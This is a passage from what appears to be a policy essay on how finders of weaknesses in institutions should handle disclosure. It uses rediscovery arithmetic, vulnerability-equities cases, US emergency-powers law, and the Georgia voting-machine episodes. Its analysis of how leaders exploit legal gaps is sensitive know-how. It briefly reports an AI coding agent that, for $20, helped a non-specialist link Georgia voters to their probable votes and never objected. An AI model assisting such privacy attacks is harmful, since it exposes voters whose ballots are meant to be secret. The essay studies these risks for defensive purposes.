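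GAO, the US auditor that reviewed weapons security, measures the share of its past recommendations that the government has carried out. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* puts this at 77% after five years, below the target of 80%. The previous year's figure was 70%, but it was measured after four years, so the rise doesn't show that agencies became quicker. GAO switched to five years because the problems it studies increasingly involve several agencies, which take longer to act.

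Congress is slower. GAO (2026) reports that it has suggested more than 1,150 actions to Congress since 2000 and closed nearly 80% of them. In April 2026, 277 were open, and Congress had fully dealt with 11 in the previous 11 months. At that rate, clearing the list would take more than 20 years, though Congress also deals with some items in part. OrangeSlices AI's *Recommendations for Congress* summarizes the 2025 list, in which 159 of the 272 open items had been open for at least four years.

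Most official recommendations lead to some action, but it usually takes years. This record is probably too encouraging a guide to fixing constitutional weaknesses. Reforms to Christmas savings clubs or government contracts seldom threaten the power of the people who have to approve them, and an official body's recommendation carries more weight than a scholar's letter.

### The chance that somebody else finds it first

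Suppose a finder reports a weakness privately and keeps quiet until the repair. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, the chance that at least one other party finds the weakness within t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t

At RAND's old rate for software flaws, 5.7% a year, the chance is about 1.4% over 90 days and 44% over ten years.

Other software has higher rediscovery rates. An abstract quoted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives 15% to 20% within a year, although the corrected figures from Herr and colleagues are generally lower. Nobody has measured a rate for the AI era, so the 50% in this table is an assumption.

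| Yearly chance of rediscovery | 90 days | 16 months | 40 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 8% | 18% | 44% |
| 20% | 5% | 26% | 52% | 89% |
| 50% | 16% | 60% | 90% | 99.9% |

The electronic trade documents fix took 16 months, and the reform came 40 months after Foley's article. At RAND's rate, a weakness would probably stay secret for either length of time, but at 50% a year it probably wouldn't stay secret for even the shorter one.

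By the same formula, a finder who will accept a 5% chance of rediscovery can wait about ten and a half months at RAND's rate, 12 weeks at 20% a year and 27 days at 50%. Only the first leaves any real time for legislation, and even the trade documents bill took longer than that.

All these rates come from software, and there is no good evidence about how often people independently find the same legal gap. This could happen less often than with software, since few people read emergency statutes looking for a way to take power. But laws are public, and anyone can ask an AI model to read all of them, so people may find the same gaps, as they seem to be doing with code. The formula also assumes that the chance of rediscovery stays the same every year, but easy weaknesses turn up early and hard ones can last for decades. RAND's own figure for 90 days was under 1%, lower than the formula gives.

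Rediscovery also matters less if the person who finds the weakness can't use it. An attacker can exploit a software flaw on any day, but only people with influence over the electoral count could exploit the weaknesses in the Electoral Count Act, and mainly during a few weeks every four years. After the 2021 count, Congress had until January 2025 to repair the act and finished two years early. It would have no similar safe period to fix a weakness that a leader could use at any moment.

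This arithmetic doesn't apply to a weakness that is already public. Foley's argument was online from September 2019, so nobody had to rediscover it.

### What can happen within weeks

An institution can reduce the danger before it finishes the repair, and officials have several ways to do this without legislation.

Some of them bear directly on Foley's worst case, in which the military does not know who the president is. On 12 January 2021, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, sent the armed forces a memo stating that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on 20 January. The memo came only six days after the attack on the Capitol, but Congress had already certified the result. If the count had still been in dispute, the chiefs would have had no certified result to cite. No rule requires their successors to send such a memo.

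In a letter issued on the day of the count, Pence publicly committed to a reading of the vice president's powers. Congress later wrote much the same reading into law, but until then another vice president could have taken a different view.

Courts can be quick when someone has already acted. On 28 August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, arranged to suspend parliament for five weeks shortly before the country was due to leave the European Union. On 24 September the UK Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful, and parliament met the next day. The judges held that a prime minister needs a reasonable justification for stopping parliament from doing its work. They did not set a maximum length, so a future government could still test the ruling with a shorter suspension or a better justification.

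Institutions can also change their internal rules. Since January 2003, the House has required its speaker to keep a list of members to fill in temporarily if the post falls vacant. The House adopted the rule in response to the 2001 attacks but first used it in October 2023, when it removed Kevin McCarthy as speaker and Patrick McHenry, the first name on his list, stepped in. McHenry could preside over the election of a new speaker, but members disagreed about whether he could do much else. The House passed no major legislation for three weeks. An AI company could change its rules faster, because its executives seldom need a vote.

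Practice exercises are another option. In the summer of 2020, according to PBS, more than 2,000 people joined a federal drill on problems that might arise during the November election. The drill mainly covered election day, and it could not change the wording of the 1887 act.

For statutes and constitutions, then, the third condition is realistic only if a mitigation counts as the fix. A finder might reasonably ask for a mitigation within a month or two and allow years for the repair. But it is hard to keep a weakness secret while telling people how to guard against it. The Joint Chiefs sent their memo to all of the armed forces, and a similar memo about an undisclosed gap in the chain of command would probably reach the press within a day.

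A mitigation can also reduce the pressure on the people who should make the repair. The special elections law and the quorum rule have been used in place of an amendment on House vacancies for 21 years, and opponents of an amendment can now argue that those measures are enough.

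## What if the body that could fix the weakness would exploit it?

Coordinated disclosure works only if the owner of a system would rather fix a weakness than exploit it. Software vendors nearly always would. Governments are less predictable, because they can have a software flaw fixed to protect their own citizens or keep it secret to break into other people's computers.

### Governments that use software flaws

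*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* notes that US agencies had used software flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no process for weighing their competing interests until 2010. The National Security Council oversees the current process, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The NSA runs the secretariat, even though it has an interest in keeping flaws secret.

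The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret from Microsoft for reportedly more than five years while exploiting it with a tool called EternalBlue. Early in 2017, after learning that someone had stolen the tool, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Many of the victims had not installed the patch, but they would have had years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

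The NSA itself found the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, so the case doesn't show a state exploiting somebody's report. But even the NSA could not keep its own tools secret, so a finder who tells a government has to worry about theft as well as misuse.

The NSA's overall record is hard to judge. In 2015 it announced that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of them to gather intelligence. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that the agency was praised for this, but expresses doubt that its priorities had changed much.

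Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) points out that the government can therefore learn of a flaw before a foreign vendor has patched it.

In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US research organization, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with a national response centre, whose partners include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes the result as a supply of unpatched flaws to state-sponsored hackers. A US congressional commission had already concluded, in USCC (2022), that the spy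 agency exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft also suspected a link, because Chinese groups used more zero-days in the first year of the rule. That increase could have other causes, and the public evidence is stronger on who can read the reports than on which attacks came from them.

The Chinese rule also puts pressure on finders. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed ordinary coordinated disclosure and privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the volunteers who maintain the program. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

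### Europe's reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower rule. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw only when they have reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation. The reports go to ENISA and a national security response team, which passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale.

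Security experts objected while the law was still a draft. In October 2023, 56 of them signed an open letter, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In the letter, published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that the law would give dozens of government agencies a live database of unpatched flaws. They said agencies could use the database for surveillance, thieves could break into it, and researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if every report led to many government notices. They wanted the law to explicitly ban using the reports to gather intelligence or carry out attacks, and to require manufacturers to report flaws only after a fix was available.

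The EU did not go that far, but it allowed for delays. The rules appear in the law itself, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, and in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025):

- The first national team can hold a report back when sharing it would do more harm than good, for instance if the manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours or if the report alone would let an unskilled attacker build an exploit.
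- It can leave out another country's team if a security breach or poor resources cast doubt on that team's ability to keep the report secret.
- In particularly exceptional cases, a manufacturer can keep most of the details even from ENISA for a time.

These safeguards mostly deal with leaks. The Commission's grounds for leaving out a national team cover the team's ability to keep reports secret, but not the risk that its government would pass them to its spies. The articles on who receives reports do not ban intelligence use either. The reporting duty covers only flaws attackers are already exploiting, which limits the damage because some attackers already know about a flaw before any government is told about it. It is too early to tell whether anyone has misused a report.

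The reporting duty also doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw. In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect the reports to put pressure on manufacturers anyway. A separate duty to release security updates begins in December 2027.

The US government has set up a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. A June 2026 executive order, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), told the Treasury to work with several officials, including the director of the NSA, to form it. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws was a "juicy target" and that the Treasury lacks the trust CERT/CC has built over decades. The government has said little about how the clearinghouse will work.

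### Emergency powers

US emergency law has a well-known weakness that helps the very person who would normally have to sign the repair.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president broad discretion to declare a national emergency, which unlocks standby powers that Congress has written into other laws. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 provisions, including powers to take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, and control domestic transport. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration.

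The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute where Goitein works, keeps a public database of the powers that gives the conditions for each one and any occasions on which a president has used it. When it released the first version, it asked Congress to review the powers and warned that some had great potential for abuse. This was in effect a public vulnerability report to Congress, one of the owners. Presidents have made little use of many of these powers, but Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could change that.

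Congress could originally end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot use such "legislative vetoes". The ruling also disabled the check in the emergency law. Two years later Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

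Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With full attendance, a president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the House did not have enough votes to override him.

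*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the best-known proposal for repairing the act, the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A president would need a majority in each house to continue an emergency, whereas today a little over a third of one house is enough. The bill did not become law. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress and a June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require Congress to approve renewals.

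A president can veto these bills too, and may want to keep emergency powers because they are convenient, even without planning a coup. Reform has also stalled when Trump was not president. Diamond writes that Congress had an opportunity after Trump's first term, but the effort fizzled out. POGO, a government watchdog, counts more than 40 continuing emergencies, the oldest from 1979, and notes that presidents of both parties have routinely renewed them. Joe Biden tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt.

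### The test since 2025

Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, by Goitein's count, while Biden declared 11 in four years. Diamond counted orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency", excluding those under the main economic sanctions law. He found that Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency. Diamond's method misses some uses of emergency powers and may include some orders that mention an emergency without using those powers. Both writers want tighter limits on the president.

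The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that the act has a fast track intended to let a simple majority reach a final vote on ending an emergency. The fast track gives committees a deadline, counted in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar days for a resolution to end the emergency behind new tariffs, so the committee's deadline could not arrive that session. This was a hack by Schneier's definition, and it disabled one of the few checks that remained after *Chadha*.

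In October 2025 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but House leaders could still prevent a vote in their chamber (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). They blocked one until February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension of the block. A day later the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (CFR, 2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, told reporters that the president would "make sure they don't repeal his tariffs" (Fortune, 2026).

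The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs later that month because the sanctions law did not authorise them. Courts can stop a president who claims more power than a statute gives, but they have been reluctant to ask whether an emergency exists. Diamond argues that if declaring an emergency is the only condition for using a power, a judge may have no standard to apply.

The Congress elected in November 2026 may try again. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges it to start passing limits, and Weiser (2026), in *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*, called for stronger checks a month earlier. The president could still veto such legislation. According to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Will Congress Finally Rein in the Presidency?* (2026), Congress will probably have more freedom to investigate than to legislate. Goitein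 suggests it could also withhold money, which may work better because the president needs Congress to pass spending bills.

Better laws offer less protection against a president who claims powers that no law grants. After the 2020 election, Trump's allies urged him to declare an emergency, impose martial law or seize voting machines, and he did none of these. Herman (2026) argues in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* that the Constitution gives presidents no basis for taking control of elections by declaring an emergency. If that is right, there is no gap in the law to report, and protection depends on whether officials and judges would refuse to go along.

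### Removing the people who receive reports

A leader can also replace the people a finder would report to. On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. The White House emails cited "changing priorities".

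Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule could embarrass a determined president and delay him, but it could not stop him from removing an inspector.

Their offices stayed open under acting heads, and nothing public suggests that anyone exploited a report held there. The danger for someone reporting a weakness is that whoever takes over the office also takes over its files. A soldier might report a gap in the chain of command to an inspector general she trusts, and a year later a loyalist could be reading her report. This becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts, and repairs to institutions often take years.

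### When is a private report worth the risk?

A simple rule can show what the decision depends on. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it compares a private report with silence. Report privately if

q × F × b > (1 − q) × (1 − a) × e

where

- q is the chance that the recipient is honest
- F is the chance that an honest recipient achieves a fix
- b is the chance that somebody else exploits the weakness if it stays open
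- a is the chance that a dishonest recipient already knows about it
- e is the chance that a dishonest recipient who learns of it from the report acts on it.

The left side is the benefit of reporting. If the recipient is honest and gets the weakness fixed, nobody else can exploit it. The right side is the harm the report might do by giving a dishonest recipient an idea that he did not already have and would use.

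Suppose b is 0.05, a is 0.5 and e is 0.1. If an honest recipient would almost certainly achieve a fix (F = 0.9), as might a chief executive who can rewrite a company rule in an afternoon, the finder should report when q is above 0.53. If an honest recipient would probably fail (F = 0.2), as might a legislator who needs two-thirds of both houses, q has to be above 0.83. A finder therefore needs to be much surer of a weak recipient's honesty than of a powerful one's, because reporting to a weak recipient carries the same risk and is less likely to lead to a fix.

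| Change to the example | q must exceed, if F = 0.9 | q must exceed, if F = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Dishonest recipient very probably knows already (a = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Others are likely to exploit the weakness (b = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Dishonest recipient is likely to act on it (e = 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The second row matters most for AI. A leader with exclusive access to the strongest models has probably already searched the law for gaps, or could do so in a day, so hiding one from him protects little. For a weakness as public as the one in the National Emergencies Act, a is close to 1, and telling the president does almost no harm, though it may not achieve anything either.

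The rule treats every exploitation as equally bad, although a president who exploits a gap probably does more damage than an outsider who exploits the same one. If the damage were three times as great, the thresholds in the first row would rise to 0.77 and 0.94. The rule also assumes that an honest recipient never leaks, and it leaves out mitigations and the risk to the finder. An employee may fear for her job, and the OpenAI dismissals will have strengthened that fear, whatever the reason for them.

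The hardest number to estimate is q, since anyone planning to seize power would try to look trustworthy. It can also change while the report is pending, as it did at the inspectors general's offices. The rule also covers only one recipient at a time.

### Telling several rivals at once

If no single recipient deserves that much trust, a finder could tell several bodies that compete with or check one another. A leader who knows his opponents have the same report can no longer count on surprising them, and an honest body can act even if another suppresses the report.

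Adding recipients also raises the chance that at least one is dishonest. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being honest, independently of the others. With three recipients, there is a 94% chance that at least one is honest, but a 78% chance that at least one is dishonest. Adding recipients is worthwhile only if an honest one can act on the report, so the choice of bodies matters more than their number.

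An opposition party has a strong reason to close a gap that the government could use against it. But it also has a reason to leak the story before an election, and if it expects to win, it may prefer to leave the gap open for its own use. Telling leaders of both parties together reduces these temptations, because each can watch the other. US law already lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, four from each party. A legislature could let a comparable group receive reports of institutional weaknesses, though its members would still have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to vote for a repair, and the text of the bill might reveal the weakness.

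Auditors are safer to report to, mainly because they have little use for the weakness themselves. The president cannot unilaterally dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which makes the GAO harder to capture than an inspector general's office. The GAO can brief a congressional committee in private, though it can only recommend a fix.

Courts are a poor choice for a private report because judges generally cannot take secret advice about a possible future case, and they rule in public.

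An allied government could keep the weakness secret, and it might privately warn a leader that it knows what he could do. But it cannot amend another country's laws, and its own spies might exploit the weakness. Britain had good reason to hear about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 because it relies on some of the same algorithms, but it has no such reason to hear about flaws in another country's emergency powers. A finder who gave a foreign state details of a gap in her own army's chain of command could also face prosecution, particularly if any of the material was classified.

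Every added recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 23% with five recipients and 75% with 27, one for each EU country. Even at 1% each, the chance with 27 is 24%. The EU's provisions for delaying reports are meant to limit this risk, and parts of them could work for institutions. A finder could start with one auditor and one senior legislator from each party, give them only what they need to judge the danger, and tell other bodies later if nothing happens.

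Warning rivals helps more when exploiting the weakness depends on surprise. A hidden gap in the rules on who commands a robot unit is most useful to a plotter if nobody has prepared for it, so warning two or three rivals could greatly reduce the chance that he tries to use it. A president doesn't need surprise to declare an emergency and can do so while both parties, GAO and the courts are watching. His rivals then need the power to stop him, and Chadha left Congress with little of it. If they cannot stop him, a finder may have to consider publishing the weakness.

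## If the weakness stays open, should the finder publish?

In software, a finder usually publishes once the deadline has passed, even if there is no patch. Someone who has found a gap in an institution first has to ask whether the institution's potential defenders or its potential attackers would learn more from publication.

### Swire's model

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each is right. He asked how far a disclosure would tip off attackers to something they would otherwise have missed, and how far it would help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them. The two answers give four cases, each with Swire's name for it:

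| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: it hardly matters | Open source: publish |

Whether the finder should publish depends heavily on how often attackers can try. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, because attackers have not yet learned from earlier attempts. Attackers can try repeatedly, with little effort, to break firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, so the details of how these work do not stay secret for long.

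Public disclosure also does more good when the defenders are numerous strangers, when there is no way to tell them without also telling potential attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. An army, by contrast, knows its own people, and can tell them a secret and order them to act on it.

There is some evidence from software that publishing a flaw in full helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* uses 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully published flaws began sooner and spread faster. In a post for LSE, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on the fully published flaws also ended sooner. That is some comfort to a software company, but much less to a country, where one early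 attack might succeed and leave nobody able to undo it.

For the attacker, a seizure of power resembles Swire's military case. He may get only one attempt and cannot rehearse it with real troops, so surprise is valuable. But he can have an AI model search the law for gaps as often as he likes without anyone noticing. Secrecy therefore protects a gap in the wording of a law less well than it protects, say, a list of officers who would obey an unlawful order.

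The defenders look more like those of open-source software. Legislators, soldiers, judges, civil servants and ordinary citizens may all have to recognise an attempted seizure of power within hours and refuse to go along with it, and nobody can brief only the loyal ones.

So publication could help both sides a lot, and the model does not say which effect is larger. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, called it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks things as high or low without numbers. A rough calculation can at least show what the finder would need to estimate. Publish if

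d < p × s

where

- p is the chance that a plotter knows about the weakness, or will find it before anyone repairs it, if the finder stays silent
- s is the chance that his attempt succeeds when nobody expects it
- d is the chance that it succeeds when everybody has read about the weakness.

If s is 60% and p is 50%, the finder should publish only if doing so would bring the attempt's chance of success below 30%. With the same s, that threshold rises to 54% if p is 90% and falls to 6% if p is 10%.

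The calculation assumes a single plotter who tries whenever he knows how. The case for publication is stronger if it might deter him, and weaker if it might give somebody else the idea. If nobody could stop him even with warning, d equals s, and publication is useful only if it leads to a repair.

### Locks that everybody in the trade knew about

Many offices and student dormitories use master-keyed locks, in which each person's key opens one door and a master key opens all of them. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, worked out that someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key using cheap materials and little skill.

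In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) explains that he first circulated the details quietly among locksmiths, police and security researchers. He went public in January 2003, after seeing signs that the method was spreading in the underground. By then he thought secrecy was impossible and a warning would do more good than harm. He had no cheap fix. Building owners could stop using master keys, replace the locks with a less common design, or divide a building into several systems so that one copied key would open fewer doors.

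The New York Times covered the paper, and locksmiths were furious. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) describes several days of letters, most arguing both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He had heard that locksmiths had known about it for more than 50 years without warning their customers. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, writes that the techniques were over a century old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keying.

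If the locksmiths were right that everyone in the trade knew the method, that was a good argument for publishing it. Professional burglars could learn it, while the people paying for the locks didn't know about it. Some institutional weaknesses are probably like this too. If John Cameron was right that Australia's main parties had agreed not to expose each other's dual citizens, insiders there had kept a similar secret from voters.

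It is harder to say what publication achieved. Blaze believed that safer designs had failed in the market because customers never learned why they needed them. Cohen (2003), in a reply to *Keep it secret, stupid!*, asked whether Blaze had looked into what better locks cost, or how often burglars used each method of breaking in. Those are fair questions, and there appear to be no figures on whether customers switched after 2003. Imitators are also hard to count, because making the key leaves no evidence. Two decades later, Blaze still wrote about the weakness in the present tense.

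### Georgia's voting machines

The state of Georgia uses the same touchscreen voting machines in every county. In 2020 a federal court let the plaintiffs in a lawsuit have one tested. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on it and found flaws in almost every part an attacker could reach. The worst could let malicious software spread from a county's central computer to all of its touchscreens. Halderman (2023) gives the order of events:

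| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | The researchers file their report under seal, and the state's lawyers receive it |
| December 2021 | The court tells the parties to share it with the manufacturer, Dominion |
| February 2022 | The court lets the researchers send it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which runs a disclosure programme |
| June 2022 | CISA confirms nine flaws in a public notice with few details |
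| March 2023 | Federal officials certify Dominion's updated software |
| June 2023 | The court releases the report, minus a few technical details |

Shortly before the release, Georgia announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. Halderman thought this was worse than doing nothing, because attackers would know which software the state would be using and have about 18 months to prepare.

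Georgia did not update the system statewide after the election either. As of August 2026, it had not done so since buying the system in 2019, according to *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026). Officials had estimated that installation would cost $15 million, and *‘It just wasn’t going to happen’* (Amy, 2026) reports that the Republican legislature never gave the Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, the money. Disclosure led the manufacturer to finish a patch before the full report came out, but publishing the report did not get Georgia to install it.

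Nobody has found evidence that anyone used the flaws to change votes. This does not prove that publishing was safe, since an attacker would also need access to the equipment. But some people had already gained that access in early 2021, when officials in one county let outsiders copy the software, which then circulated widely. The report that might have alerted the public was soon afterwards sealed for two years.

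Secrecy also damaged trust, because people could claim almost anything about a report that hardly anyone was allowed to read. While it was sealed, one of the plaintiffs emailed a summary of its findings to every county in Georgia, according to a Votebeat column quoted by Election Law Blog. Fox News and Louisiana's secretary of state asked the court for a copy, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Raffensperger dismissed the "secret report" as paid opinion written to help liberal activists and, in a statement carried by AllOnGeorgia, called on Halderman to seek its release. The judge complained about the report's "political treatment".

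### What AI did to an old disclosure

A second flaw in Dominion's equipment shows that the danger from publishing a weakness can grow for years. In October 2022, a research team that included Halderman disclosed a weakness in ballot scanners that could reveal how people had voted but not change their votes. Many places installed an update, and some states do not release the records an attacker would need, according to ABC News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026). Georgia neither installed the update nor withheld the records, and its officials thought the method was too convoluted for anyone to bother with.

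That was a reasonable guess in 2022. In 2026 Max Springer of Princeton University, who is not a security researcher, gave the published paper and some public records to an AI coding agent, which cost him $20 and never objected. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), he writes that within hours he could work out the order in which voters had cast about 1.5 million ballots in the May primary. With further public records, he matched more than 2,200 people in two counties to their probable votes. A state official replied that the matching still involved guesswork, and Springer cannot fully check the matches without learning how real people voted.

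Springer concludes that researchers have to reconsider how they disclose flaws. When the 2022 team published, a trained programmer needed weeks or months to turn a paper into a working attack, and that delay protected places that had not patched. A finder who publishes an unrepaired weakness today should assume that readers' tools will keep improving while the weakness stays open.

His demonstration had some effect. In July 2026 the state told counties to withhold some of the records he had used, a mitigation that cost almost nothing. Officials had known about the flaw since 2022, so they seem to have acted because of the working attack rather than the paper.

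### Flaws as a pretext

Georgia also shows that somebody who wants to overturn an election can use a published flaw as an argument without exploiting it, a danger software companies seldom face.

In autumn 2026, less than two weeks before early voting began, the executive director of Georgia's State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the state's voting machines and impose extra security measures before the midterms. *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026) reports that the requested upgrades included fixes for long-known flaws. The board's only Democrat called the request a "bad-faith attempt" to prepare a challenge to results that Republicans might not like. Republicans' own remarks gave this suspicion some basis. When a board member earlier proposed disqualifying the machines over privacy, the Republican chairman said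 that it wasn't "just about ballot secrecy", according to Capitol Beat's *Assault on Georgia voting system intensifies ahead of November elections* (2026). Donald Trump had said in January that he regretted not sending the National Guard to seize Georgia's machines after the 2020 election.

Blaming the researchers for this would be unfair. Trump's supporters were making false claims about the machines in 2020, before Halderman and Springall wrote their report, and Halderman has repeatedly said there is no evidence that anyone hacked that election. He argues that trust depends on how officials respond to a flaw. Georgia's officials left the flaws unfixed, so anyone who wanted to cast doubt on a result could still cite real ones.

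### The exercises that became a plot

In June 2020, the Transition Integrity Project ran four exercises on how the coming US presidential election might go wrong. Sixty-seven people, including former officials and campaigners from both parties, played in teams representing groups such as the two campaigns, elected officials and the media. A team could attempt any move. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and referees and dice determined the result. In some exercises, the Trump team persuaded state legislatures to send rival electors to Congress or sent troops into cities.

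The organisers published their findings that August. Rosa Brooks, one of the founders, wrote in an article quoted by Election Law Blog (2020) that identifying the most serious risks might be the best way to avert a disaster. The Transition Integrity Project had another reason to publish, which follows from Swire's model. It thought almost every way of protecting the election depended on large numbers of people being ready to protest peacefully, and nobody can prepare a mass protest in secret.

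Within weeks, Trump's supporters were describing the exercises as a rehearsal for a coup. Michael Anton, a former Trump administration official, presented them in his essay *The Coming Coup?* as part of a Democratic plan. The project had warned planners that a disputed election "may well be a street fight, not a legal battle". In The American Mind's *From Death Threats to Lies* (2020), Anton wrote that it had "promised" a street fight. He also claimed that the financier George Soros had paid for the exercises, but The Forward's *A former Trump official dreamed up a George Soros-funded ‘coup’ conspiracy* (2020) found no sign of this in tax filings. The Forward also cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study that found the essay was among the links most often shared by online communities that spread hate speech.

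Participants in the mock election exercise received threats. Talking Points Memo's *How The Right Branded A Mock Election Exercise As A Dry Run* (2020) points out that the accusation that Democrats were plotting a coup had already come up in one of the games, where Trump's team provoked Biden's in order to make it. In another game, Biden's team encouraged western states to threaten secession after he lost the Electoral College. The organisers were exploring what desperate people might do, but a hostile reader could quote the scenario as a plan.

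Two conservative groups, the Claremont Institute and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, copied the format for their own exercise in the autumn. Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* (2020) describes a fight that lasts until Congress counts the votes on 6 January. AlterNet (2021) calls the exercise a response to the earlier project and says most of its predictions failed. Four years later another conservative group copied the earlier project's name as well. Ten days before Joe Biden withdrew from the race, Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore (2024) presented the work of a "2024 Transition Integrity Project" in *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power*. They feared that Biden would try to hold on to power, according to The Federalist's *In 2020 the Left Predicted Trump Would Cling to Office* (2024).

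John Eastman, who later advised Vice President Pence to block the count, took part in the Claremont exercise, according to an article quoted by Election Law Blog. No public evidence shows that the first project's warning gave Trump's lawyers the idea. Foley had published the weakness in the Electoral Count Act a year earlier, and an election lawyer could have found it without either exercise.

The benefits are just as hard to establish. The project told the public to expect a slow count and a president who would refuse to concede, and both happened. This warning may have made some officials and journalists more ready to resist, but many other people were giving the same one. The case shows fairly clearly that a warning about a particular leader will seem to many of his supporters like an attack on him. If the defence depends on those supporters recognising a seizure of power, publication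 may help less than Swire's model suggests.

### Between silence and full publication

The finder can also publish part of what she knows.

The finder might announce only that a weakness exists. Project Zero's early notices, on trial since July 2025, name only the vendor and product. This puts mild pressure on the owner and lets users expect a patch. It works because a product may contain millions of lines of code, so naming it reveals little about where the weakness is. But an emergency statute may be only a few dozen pages long, and naming it could give an attacker with a good AI model nearly everything he needs.

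The finder might describe the kind of weakness without saying where it is, as GAO did when it reported on the Pentagon's weapons. That works when many systems share the problem, but a country has only one constitution, so mentioning "a gap in the rules on succession" nearly gives away the location. When Dan Kaminsky announced a DNS flaw in 2008 and withheld the details, someone published a good guess at them within 13 days, without the help of AI.

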